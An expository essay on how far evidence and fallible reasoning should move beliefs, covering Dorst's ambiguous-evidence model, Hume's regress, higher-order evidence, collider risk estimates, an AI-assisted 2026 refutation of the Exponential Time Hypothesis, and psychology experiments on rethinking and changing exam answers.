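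Haley should be certain of heads if she finds a word, but if she doesn't, she may wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Dorst suggests that a string containing a word may also look subtly word-like, and that Haley can respond to this without being sure that it does. In his simple model, she finds half the words that are there. The table compares this model with ordinary conditionalization on whether she found a word.

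| What happens | Probability | Credence in heads by conditionalization | Credence in heads in the ambiguous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

Haley's credences in the last column are never less accurate than the conditionalizer's, and are more accurate when she misses a word. But she can predict that her credence will rise on average from 0.5 to about 0.58. Adopting 0.58 beforehand would still be a mistake, because she knows the coin is fair.

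Her shift also passes the movement test, because she starts at 0.5. Expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 1/12.

Dorst counts a change as rational if the person would want her later self to make her decisions, whatever the decision. He proves that if people can always be sure which credences are rational, this standard is equivalent to the martingale property. If they can't always be sure, someone can meet the standard and still violate the property, as Haley does.

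He then proves a more surprising result. Suppose Haley does a long series of searches, each with a new coin, and forgets each string afterwards. She starts out about 50% confident that more than half the coins landed heads. She can expect every search to make her more accurate about the coins, yet she can predict that by the end she will be almost certain that more than half landed heads. Her forgetting would violate his original standard, so he has to relax it to require that each change be an improvement only on the questions she should care about.

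### The word-completion experiment

Dorst recruited 250 people online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Some saw word strings. A string was completable for "Headsers" if a coin had landed heads, and for "Tailsers" if it had landed tails. Each person saw two completable and two uncompletable strings.

The others saw marbles drawn from urns. For Headsers in this group, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin had landed heads, and two non-black marbles if it had landed tails. For Tailsers it was the reverse. A black marble showed how the coin had landed. A non-black marble was weak but unambiguous evidence, since it should lower a Headser's credence in heads, or a Tailser's credence in tails, from 1/2 to 1/3. This let him check whether people were simply underreacting to weak evidence.

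| Evidence | Headsers' average credence in heads | Tailsers' average credence in heads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word strings | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The gap was significantly larger for word strings, as Dorst had predicted. He had not planned the best statistical test of this in advance, but the comparison he had planned showed a difference in the same direction.

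The evidence for his explanation is weaker. If people can sense words that they fail to find, those who miss a word should be more confident that there is one than those looking at an uncompletable string. Among participants who said they had found no word, average confidence was 42% for completable strings and 39% for uncompletable ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Dorst instead counted everyone who was less than 100% confident as not having found a word, the averages were 52% and 45%. This difference was significant, but he chose the definition after seeing the data. In his simple model, the averages would be 67% and 33%.

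Dorst also reports that the groups became more accurate. For Headsers, the squared error fell from 0.250 to 0.167. But he calculated this from the group's average credences, which hides the errors of individuals who were too high or too low. Using the standard deviations he reports, the average squared error of Headsers' individual judgments is about 0.249, almost the same as if they had all stayed at 50%. Dorst regards people's actual credences as noisy versions of the rational ones, so random errors may be hiding an improvement. But the experiment doesn't show that these predictable changes made people more accurate.

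### Objections to the argument

The standard Bayesian objection is that Haley must have observed something, even if only a hunch, and should conditionalize on it. Suppose that when she finds no word, she has a hunch that one exists 2/3 of the time if she has missed a word and 1/3 of the time if there is none. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2 with the hunch and 1/5 without it. Her average credence, including the cases where she finds a word, is 1/2, so she can use an unreliable hint without her credence changing in a predictable direction.

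Dorst replies that this account assumes she is always certain what evidence she has. If she can be sensitive to whether a string is word-like without being certain of it, the calculation doesn't apply. This reply is fair for faint impressions but less convincing once she has written down a number, because she can then treat the number as an instrument reading and check how often the strings she gave that number turned out to contain words.

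Huttegger doubts that situations like Haley's are genuine learning. He relies on an argument by the philosopher Bernhard Salow that ambiguous evidence would let people rig their own investigations. If Haley wanted to believe that a coin had landed heads, she could choose the Headsers' task over the Tailsers'. Huttegger admits that such arguments aren't decisive, and his theorem doesn't rule out her case, because her starting credences are a weighted average of her possible later ones. The weights are 3/4 on the state she is in when there is no word, 1/4 on the state in which she finds one, and 0 on the state in which she misses one. Her shift therefore counts as possible learning under the theorem only because missing a word gets no weight, even though she expects to miss one a quarter of the time.

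A sharper objection is that Haley could lose money by betting on her credences. Before each search, she could sell a trader a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Afterwards she could buy it back at a price equal to her new credence. She would pay 58 cents on average, so she would lose about $83 over 1,000 coins. But in Dorst's model, she could learn from the trader's offer. If the price were 33 cents, she would infer that there was no word and refuse to pay it. The participants couldn't protect themselves this way, because they already knew their own credences and couldn't infer the answers from them. The same trades would have cost the Headsers about 8 cents a ticket on average.

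The argument is weakest for a long series. After 1,000 searches, Haley has found about 250 words. Since she knew from the start that she misses half of them, she can estimate that about 250 more are hidden among her 750 failures, for a total of 500 heads. But her credences for the individual coins add up to 583 heads. With these credences, she is practically certain that more than half the coins landed heads, which is true only about half the time. Her average squared error on that question is about 0.5, twice what it would be if she had stayed at 50%.

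Dorst answers that Haley can't rationally return to her earlier opinion, because lowering her credence about any particular coin would seem to her to make it less accurate. He accepts, though, that at the start she wouldn't trust the opinion she would end up with. So he makes a reasonable case for each step, but a poor one for relying on the final opinion. If Haley can foresee this, she can decide before the first search to answer the overall question based on the number of words she finds.

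## How far fallible reasoning should move a belief

Omar looks after a road bridge that has stood for forty years. He thinks it about 1% likely that a severe storm would bring it down. Then one evening, using drawings he has had on file since he took the job, he works out an argument that it would. He can't find a mistake in the argument, but he has missed mistakes in other arguments, so he can be sure only that this one looks sound to him.

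### What error rates allow

Suppose an argument of this kind looks sound to Omar 90% of the time when its conclusion is true and 5% of the time when its conclusion is false. The Bayes factor is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so his odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, a credence of about 15%. In 10,000 such cases, the argument would look sound for 90 of the 100 true conclusions and 495 of the 9,900 false ones. Only 90 of the 585 arguments that looked sound would have a true conclusion.

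The result depends mostly on how often he is taken in by arguments for false conclusions.

| How often an argument for a false conclusion looks sound | Bayes factor | Omar's new credence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 18 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 99% |

These error rates limit how far any argument can move him. If he accepts 5% of arguments for false conclusions, the Bayes factor can't exceed 20, however compelling the argument feels. Moving from 1% to 90% takes a factor of 891, so he could accept at most one in 891 such arguments. That would be hard to show, because even if he had correctly rejected 2,000 of them in a row, his true error rate could easily be higher than one in 891. The 5% also assumes that he didn't try twenty lines of argument and keep the one that worked, which would make the argument a selected one, like the consultant's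 case for the tram.

Omar's argument has ten steps. If each is 95% likely to be sound, and mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But mistakes may not be independent, since misreading the scale of one drawing could spoil several steps at once. Depending on how the mistakes are correlated, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

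Omar can't consistently believe there is a 60% chance that every step is sound and only a 15% chance that the bridge would fall, because if every step is sound, the bridge would fall. The conflict arises because the 95% figure comes from ordinary arguments, most of which have believable conclusions. An argument for something he had good reason to doubt is more likely than usual to contain a mistake, even if he can't find it. If he ends up at 15% and still treats the steps as independent and equally reliable, his credence in each step can be at most 83%.

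### Hume's regress

David Hume argued in "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that doubts of this kind, followed consistently, would leave nobody believing anything. The rules of arithmetic are certain, he wrote, but the people who apply them make mistakes. A careful person should therefore judge each result partly by how often he has gone wrong before, which turns all knowledge into probability. But that judgment is also fallible, so he should allow for mistakes in it, and then for mistakes in the allowance. Hume claimed that each review reduces the remaining confidence until none is left. If each review multiplied Omar's confidence in a sum by 0.95, his confidence would be below one half after 14 reviews and below 1% after 90.

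The usual reply is that doubt about an estimate doesn't always lower it. Suppose Omar thinks he gets sums right 95% of the time, but isn't sure of the figure. If it is equally likely to be 92% or 98%, the chance that his latest sum is right is still 95%. He should change the figure only if he learns that he tends to overrate or underrate himself.

A person's confidence can survive an endless series of reductions. If the first review took away 10% of it, the next 1%, the next 0.1% and so on, it would settle at about 89% of its original level. If Omar lost all confidence in his argument about the bridge, he would go back to thinking a collapse was 1% likely, because a worthless argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

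Hume didn't expect anyone to follow the regress to its end. He thought that nature makes people form beliefs just as it makes them breathe, and that the mind soon loses track of long chains of doubts about doubts. For him, this showed that belief doesn't come from reasoning alone. The start of his argument still holds despite the reply. A valid proof guarantees its conclusion, but a person checking a proof can make mistakes, so his confidence in the conclusion should depend on how reliably he checks.

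### Arguments that are less reliable than their answers

The possibility of a mistake matters most when an argument gives an extremely low probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability a reader needs is

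P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the probability of the catastrophe. That is almost all of the total, which is about a thousand times the report's figure.

The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were slips in rounding or copying.

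Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, based on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars. If each of the analysis's about 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

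In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. It relied on the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence than it seems, because even in a universe where such disasters were common, any observer would be on a planet that had survived. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The reassuring conclusion therefore still held, as can happen even when an argument for it fails.

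A later study of the Large Hadron Collider shows how to guard against such failures with backup arguments, each covering some of the cases in which the earlier ones fail. It first argued that any tiny black holes the collider produced would evaporate. In case that was wrong, it argued that stable black holes would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. In case that was wrong too, it calculated that they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

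*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis of how courts should handle such cases, reports that one of that study's two authors, Michelangelo Mangano, has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a credence that low by itself. The paper concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

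It is harder to say what credence should replace the report's figure. The formula needs a value for P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is for a collider. If it were also one in a billion, allowing for flaws would not change the report's figure. They reply that such a low value would need an argument of its own. They also apply their reasoning to themselves. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the remaining 10% still raises the risk from one in a billion to about one in 10 million. So the formula gives a good reason to distrust the report's figure, but the new figure depends mostly on P(X | not A), which the reader has to estimate some other way.

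### The pilot who is short of oxygen

Sometimes a person has a specific reason to doubt a specific piece of reasoning. For example, a pilot flying alone calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airfield. She then sees from her altimeter that she is high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her thinking without her noticing. The philosopher Adam Elga introduced this example, which is now a standard case of higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone is thinking rather than about the question itself.

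Suppose that before calculating, she thought there was a 50% chance that she had enough fuel. She normally gets such questions right 99% of the time, but only 60% when short of oxygen. Her calculation would ordinarily justify a credence of 99% in its answer. If she is sure she is short of oxygen, it justifies only 60%.

David Christensen argues in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that warnings of this kind should lower a person's confidence even if her reasoning was flawless. The pilot can't conclude that her brain must be working because the sum is obviously correct, since a pilot who had got the sum wrong could think the same. She has to set the calculation aside to some extent when she decides how far to trust it. Christensen accepts that she then gives her figures less weight than they deserve, since they do show that she has enough fuel. He thinks that in such cases a person may have to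 fall short of one ideal of rationality to meet another.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio resists this conclusion in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014). Suppose the pilot's rule is to trust a calculation unless there is evidence of impairment. The pilot could also misapply that rule, and could get evidence that she had. She would then need another rule for that situation, and so on without end, as with Hume's reviews. No set of rules can cover every sign that someone has misapplied it. Lasonen-Aarnio therefore allows that a pilot who did the sum correctly and ignores the altimeter may still know that she has enough fuel. But the pilot is being unreasonable, because the habit of ignoring such warnings would lead her badly astray in most other cases.

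A pilot in the cockpit can't tell whether she is in one of those other cases. Of every 100 impaired pilots who get the answer "enough fuel", about 40 don't have enough, and they feel as sure as the rest. She needs a policy she can follow without knowing which group she is in, and Christensen's advice gives her one. Lasonen-Aarnio's regress shows that this policy can't be foolproof, because the pilot has to use her impaired judgment to decide how badly the altitude has affected her.

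### Why rereading adds little

The pilot could redo the sum and Omar could reread his argument, but both would gain less than they might expect.

If Omar's second reading were independent of the first, an argument for a true conclusion would look sound to him both times in 81% of cases, and one for a false conclusion in only 0.25%. The Bayes factor for the two readings together would be 324, which would raise his credence from 1% to 77%. But if he missed a mistake the first time, he is likely to miss it again. Suppose that, of the arguments that look sound to him on the first reading, 99% of those for true conclusions and 90% of those for false ones would also look sound on the second. The factor for both readings is then 0.891 / 0.045, or 19.8, which raises his credence to about 17%, less than two percentage points higher than it was after the first reading.

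He misses the same mistakes because he brings the same assumptions to each reading. If he wrongly believes that a certain type of joint can't slip, he will pass over the step that relies on this belief each time he reads it. The argument also feels more obvious as it becomes familiar, which can create a false feeling of insight. Ten satisfying readings therefore give him little more reason to trust the argument than one does.

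Checks are more useful when they would fail for different reasons. Hume noticed that merchants didn't rely on an accountant's skill alone, but arranged their accounts so that mistakes would show up. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk records each sum in two places and compares the totals. Omar could use his method to predict how far the bridge sways in ordinary winds, and compare the answer with forty years of measurements. He could also ask another engineer to analyse the bridge without showing her his argument. If she had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, her agreement would bring his confidence to 77%. They could still share an error if the drawings were wrong.

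Ord and colleagues recommend similar precautions for assessing grave risks. They suggest having other people repeat the calculations, using other theories to derive the same figure independently, and having a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively.

### A hypothesis that fell in a week

Experts can rightly change their minds almost completely in a few days if the checks on the reasoning are good enough. In October 2026, theoretical computer scientists did so about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many of them had relied on for more than 25 years.

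The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which can be pictured as n switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its given position. The puzzle is whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps, which doubles with every extra switch. Cleverer methods are faster, but until October the running time of every known method grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable, meaning that for some number c above 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles.

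Researchers used this and a stronger version to argue that many other problems are hard. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow thought nobody could be completely confident of the stronger version, but he didn't expect anyone to disprove it soon.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the original hypothesis, and therefore the stronger version too. The model had found a method whose running time is roughly 2 raised to a constant times n log log n / √(log n). This exponent is a shrinking fraction of n as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with another refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input.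 Both companies also produced versions of their results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. That day, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false.

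A week earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow wrote that he assumes a new proof is wrong until he is convinced otherwise. He also wrote that he never fully understood some famous results and had to trust their authors and other readers. He therefore changed his mind about the hypothesis mainly on testimony, and the people who worked through the proof did the logical learning.

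### What made the change safe

An expert who went from 2% to 99% confident that the hypothesis was false would have multiplied her odds by 4,851. For that to be justified, a refutation of a true hypothesis would have to pass the same checks less than once in 4,851 times. A single careful reader isn't nearly that reliable. If a proof had 5,000 steps, a reader who was 99.9% reliable on each would check them all without a mistake less than 1% of the time. A proof-checking program doesn't become less accurate over a long proof, and it accepts a step only if the step follows from the rules, however convincing the surrounding prose is.

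The checker doesn't establish that the theorem it verifies is the intended one. Someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, and the computer will then verify a proof of something else. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, identified this as the main weakness of such proofs eight days before the announcement. Comparing the formal statement with the intended one takes much less work than checking a long proof, and an outsider did it almost at once. By 27 October, Szeider had confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's formal theorem correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

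People with no stake in OpenAI's success also did many of the other checks. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the new manuscripts as a kind of raw research data that outside experts would help make understandable. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Ryan Williams of MIT led the work on this result and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose own hypothesis was in question. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the group prepared a clearer one before publication.

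The simpler proofs were a better test than rereading, because anyone who rebuilds an argument in their own words has to supply whatever the original left out. Anthropic's result added support because its model had reached the same conclusion separately. Two language models may share some blind spots because they learned from much of the same text, but Lean would still reject a faulty step that both had missed.

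The refutation also didn't contradict anything mathematicians had proved. They had believed the hypothesis largely because decades of effort had produced no faster method, and Szeider's calculations help explain why nobody had come across this one in practice. On any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules, the algorithm that achieves OpenAI's main bound tries every setting. No computer could store a puzzle big enough to show the improvement, so experience with real puzzles was no evidence against such an algorithm.

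Fortnow was careful about how far the change should spread. The results that relied on the hypothesis have lost that support, but they may still be true. The new method gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), and whether P equals NP remains open. He did change his mind about AI. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he recalled writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and said he had failed to imagine that it would be finding the proofs itself within five years.

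### Declining to act on an argument one can't refute

Few arguments about history, politics or how to live can be verified by a proof checker. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes being convinced by conflicting arguments of this kind in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he republished in 2019. He read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a new chronology of the ancient world, and found him convincing. Then he found a rebuttal convincing, then a reply to the rebuttal, and so on. Other unorthodox historians persuaded him just as easily, though their theories contradicted one another.

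Alexander concluded that finding a theory in this field convincing gave him no evidence that it was true, because false theories looked as sound to him as true ones (a Bayes factor of 1). He decided to go with the mainstream view even when he couldn't answer the arguments against it. He thinks many people sensibly do the same with any clever argument on a subject they don't know well. He also thinks those who always act on such arguments are more likely to end up as extremists. He makes an exception for subjects where he has reason to trust his own judgment.

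Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends a milder policy in *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each part, and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several angles and limits how much any one of them can count, however extreme its answer, because an extreme answer may just mean that the model has left something out.

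Suppose forecasters expect a severe storm next week. Closing Omar's bridge would cost $6 million and a collapse would cost $200 million. By sequence thinking, a 15% chance of collapse means an expected loss of about $30 million, so he should close it. By cluster thinking, he would also consider that the bridge has survived forty years of weather, that its designers analysed it too, and that engineers who raise alarms after one evening's work are usually wrong. He might then leave it open. But he should avoid counting these points twice, because they are probably why he first put the chance of collapse at 1%.

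Under both policies, people decline to act on some arguments that are right. Of the 585 convincing arguments in the earlier example, 90 have true conclusions, and someone who ignores all 585 misses all 90. Ignoring them all is worse than acting on them all if missing a true conclusion is more than 6.5 times as bad as acting on an argument. It almost certainly isn't for a layman wondering about ancient chronology, but in the bridge example it is 33 times as bad.

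The drawback is greater if everyone adopts the policy. New ideas often begin with one person following an argument to a conclusion that nearly everybody else rejects, and experts can't correct a shared mistake if none of them will take such an argument seriously. Karnofsky recognises this and recommends sequence thinking for exploring ideas and cluster thinking for making decisions.

Omar can also have the second engineer analyse the bridge from scratch before the storm arrives, for much less than $6 million. Closing the bridge is worth its cost if the chance of collapse is above 3%. If the engineer agrees with him, his credence in a collapse rises to 77% and he should close the bridge. If she finds it safe, his credence falls to about 2%, and he can leave the bridge open even if he hasn't found the mistake in his own argument.

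## Experiments on people who think again

Omar gains little by rereading his argument about the bridge, because he tends to miss the same mistakes each time. Psychologists have studied what happens when people think again without new information. In some experiments their answers improve, while in others their opinions only become more extreme.

### Ninety seconds of thought

The social psychologist Abraham Tesser spent much of the 1970s studying the effects of "mere thought". In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) asked 64 psychology students to rate fictitious people on a scale from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly). Half the students read descriptions with four adjectives, and the other half read ones with eight. The experimenters then picked four descriptions for each student, two that she had rated +3 or +4 and two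 that she had rated −3 or −4. She reread each one, handed it back, and spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or answering unrelated questions. Then she rated the person again.

After people thought, 52% of their ratings became more extreme in the direction they already had, compared with 39% after the distraction. This difference only just reached statistical significance, and it came almost entirely from the four-adjective descriptions. Ratings for those descriptions became, on average, 0.53 points more extreme after thought and 0.34 points less extreme after distraction. Ratings for the eight-adjective descriptions moved about an eighth of a point towards neutral in both groups.

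Tesser and Cowan's explanation is that a short description leaves more room to imagine other traits. Someone who reads that a man is honest and cheerful may imagine that he is generous too, and the added traits tend to fit the reader's existing impression. Their direct evidence was weak, because students who had thought about a person didn't list more thoughts that fit their first impression than distracted students did. An earlier experiment by Sadler and Tesser, in which students thought about a likeable or dislikeable partner, did find such a difference.

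Tesser and Conlee found that attitudes were more likely to become extreme the longer people thought, at least over periods from 30 seconds to three minutes.

Credences that changed this way would violate the martingale property. But liking isn't a credence, and there is no fact about how likeable a fictitious person is. The students may even have guessed sensibly, since honest people may well be generous more often than others. The experiment found a predictable change, which is a warning sign of drift, but it couldn't test whether the students became less accurate.

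### What strengthens the effect and what reverses it

Lu (2015), in *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, reviews several decades of follow-up work, and the findings don't all agree. In one study, thinking made women's attitudes more extreme about fashion but not football, and men's more extreme about football but not fashion. This suggests people need some knowledge of a subject before thinking about it can make their views more extreme. Patricia Linville, however, found that people with simpler ideas about a subject sometimes have more extreme attitudes.

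The fashion result also seems to conflict with Tesser and Cowan's finding that fewer adjectives produced a larger effect. Both results could hold if general knowledge gives people material to fill in gaps, while specific facts about the case leave fewer gaps to fill. The effect is weaker when people have the object in front of them, which fits this explanation.

*A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) reports three experiments on how time to think affects people's confidence in their thoughts. This confidence helped explain why their attitudes became more extreme, independently of what those thoughts were. The effect reversed when people had too much time, apparently because they had trouble coming up with more thoughts and had less confidence in the ones they had.

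A person's aims and sources can change the direction of the effect. Clarkson, Valente and colleagues (2013) report in *Motivated Reflection on Attitude-Inconsistent Information* that a person who is afraid of being wrong can turn towards thoughts that conflict with her attitude. Pfeiffer, Deval and Silvera (2019) found in *The Effect of Message Credibility, Need for Cognitive Closure, and Information Sufficiency* that thinking made attitudes more extreme when they came from a credible source and more moderate when they came from a less credible one. This moderation looks more like good reasoning than drift, because a person who remembers that her source was poor ought to moderate her view.

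People's opinions can also become more extreme when they only repeat them. In *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity* (Downing, Judd and Brauer, 1992), 150 students stated their views on political issues up to six times. Views became more extreme with repetition among students who had first chosen between two words, such as "good" and "bad", but not among those who had first used a nine-point scale. The difference between the two groups fell slightly short of statistical significance, and earlier studies had found no effect of repetition on extremity. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995), 140 students talked in pairs within groups of four who broadly agreed. The schedule separated how often a student stated a view from how often she heard others speak on the same issue, and the more often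 she stated a view, the more extreme it became.

Some of this hardening may come from the way people use rating scales. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, asked people to judge colours repeatedly. Their judgments became more extreme when they answered with numbers, but not when they chose a shade. Someone who grows surer of a mild opinion may circle a higher number even though the opinion is still mild. Norris studied repeated judgments rather than silent thought, but Tesser and Cowan's students also answered with numbers.

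### Changed exam answers

Exams have answer keys, so researchers can check whether second thoughts bring people closer to the truth. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, studied the common advice to stick with one's first answer. About three in four students believe that changing answers lowers their scores. In a later account of the research, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues report that coders found 3,291 changed answers on the multiple-choice exams of 1,561 psychology students. Students went from wrong to right about twice as often as from right to wrong. A review of 33 other studies found none in which changing answers lowered people's scores overall.

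Two later studies found the same pattern. Ouyang, Harik and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, analysed the records of 27,830 people taking a medical licensing exam. Hardy, Kostal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Bubble*, ran two experiments in which students read about geology and then took a test.

| Study | People | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
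|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirtz and colleagues | 1,561 | 51% | 25% | 23% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 27,830 | 42% | 29% | 27% |
| Hardy and colleagues, first experiment | 105 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Hardy and colleagues, second experiment | 298 | 56% | 23% | 21% |

The one published study that reached the opposite conclusion contained an error, and its authors retracted the result. A reanalysis of its data found that 76% of the examinees had improved their scores by changing answers. Education Week (2013) reports similar figures from a study of 8,000 people taking a graduate admissions test. Scores improved for 72% of those who changed answers on the quantitative questions and 77% of those who did so on the verbal questions.

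The total benefit is small. In one hour of the medical exam, the average candidate went back to 16 of about 44 questions and changed 1.4 answers, for a net gain of 0.2 correct answers.

Students reopen only the answers they doubt, so their success in changing answers doesn't show that second answers are generally better than first ones. In Hardy and colleagues' first experiment, students got about two thirds of the questions right at the first attempt, but only 8 of the 46 answers they later changed had been right. Changing answers at random would have done more harm than good. The students succeeded because they could tell fairly well which answers were weak. Each extra point of confidence in an answer, on a five-point scale and relative to the student's usual level, lowered the odds that she would change it by about 45%.

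Hardy and colleagues asked some of the students to explain each choice in writing. These students took about seven times as long per question as the others in the first experiment and three times as long in the second, but their scores did not clearly improve. Two earlier experiments with the same geology text had found that written explanations improved scores on an immediate test, so it remains unclear whether thinking harder about each answer helps.

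Students' memories are a poor guide to whether changing their answers helped. Wirtz and colleagues gave people part of a graduate or college admissions test, and had them mark two answers when they were unsure and say which had come first. First instincts were wrong more often than second guesses, but the participants remembered the opposite. The researchers proposed that people regret giving up a right answer more than failing to correct a wrong one, and so remember it more easily. They tested this with a mock game show in which always sticking with the first answer and always switching led to the same number of right answers. Viewers still remembered sticking as the better strategy.

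In *The instinct fallacy*, Couchman and colleagues (2016) had students rate their confidence in each answer during a real exam. Those ratings predicted which answers were right much better than the impressions students formed afterwards.

### Averaging two guesses of one's own

A student can't average two answers to a multiple-choice question, but she can average two guesses at a number. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Slow Searching's *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2014) notes in its summary of the paper that guessing again helps much less than asking somebody else. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as another person's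 guess, and a second guess three weeks later about a third as much.

Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that the delay helped because people forgot their first guess and the facts they had used to make it. Steegen and colleagues (2014) published their plan in advance and repeated the experiment. They again found that averaging the two guesses helped, whether people made the second guess immediately or three weeks later.

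Averaging works because of a simple piece of algebra:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the two guesses − (half the gap between them)².

In an example from *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd* (2023), the true answer is 40 and someone guesses 25 and then 35. The squared errors are 225 and 25, which average 125. Half the gap between the guesses is 5, and subtracting its square from 125 gives 100, the squared error of the average guess, 30. The second guess was closer than the average, but they couldn't have known that. If they had repeated their first guess, the gap would have been zero and averaging wouldn't have helped.

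Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make people's second guesses more different from their first. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. Some of the students then had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and produce a new one. The British Psychological Society reports that the average of these students' two answers was 4.1% more accurate than their first answer, compared with 0.3% for students who just guessed twice.

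White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the special instructions added nothing. Students without the instructions often repeated their first answer, and the original measure of accuracy depended on how often they did so. With other measures, the difference between the groups disappeared. White and Antonakis suggest that people have some sense of when they can't improve on an answer, and leave it alone unless told to change it. Both sides accept that averaging helps, and in their reply Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite eight papers that support this, including White and Antonakis's own.

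A much larger study, Van de Calseyde and Efendić's *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (2025), explains when a very different second guess is worth having. It included three experiments with 2,884 people in total. In the first two, participants answered questions from a set of 120, all with percentages as answers. Later, half of them simply guessed again, while the other half answered as they thought a friend who often disagreed with them would.

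Imagining the friend made participants' two guesses differ more. The guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth 36% of the time in the first experiment and 42% in the second, compared with 21% and 18% for ordinary second guesses. But the overall gain in accuracy could easily have been due to chance in the first experiment and was barely distinguishable from zero in the second. It was clearer that imagining the friend improved accuracy on difficult questions and reduced it on easy ones.

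The same algebra shows why. Suppose the true answer is 40. If someone's first guess is 25, averaging it with a second guess improves on it whenever the second guess is between 25 and 85. If the first guess is 38, the second has to be between 38 and 46. A guess from an imaginary opponent will often fall in the wide range but seldom in the narrow one.

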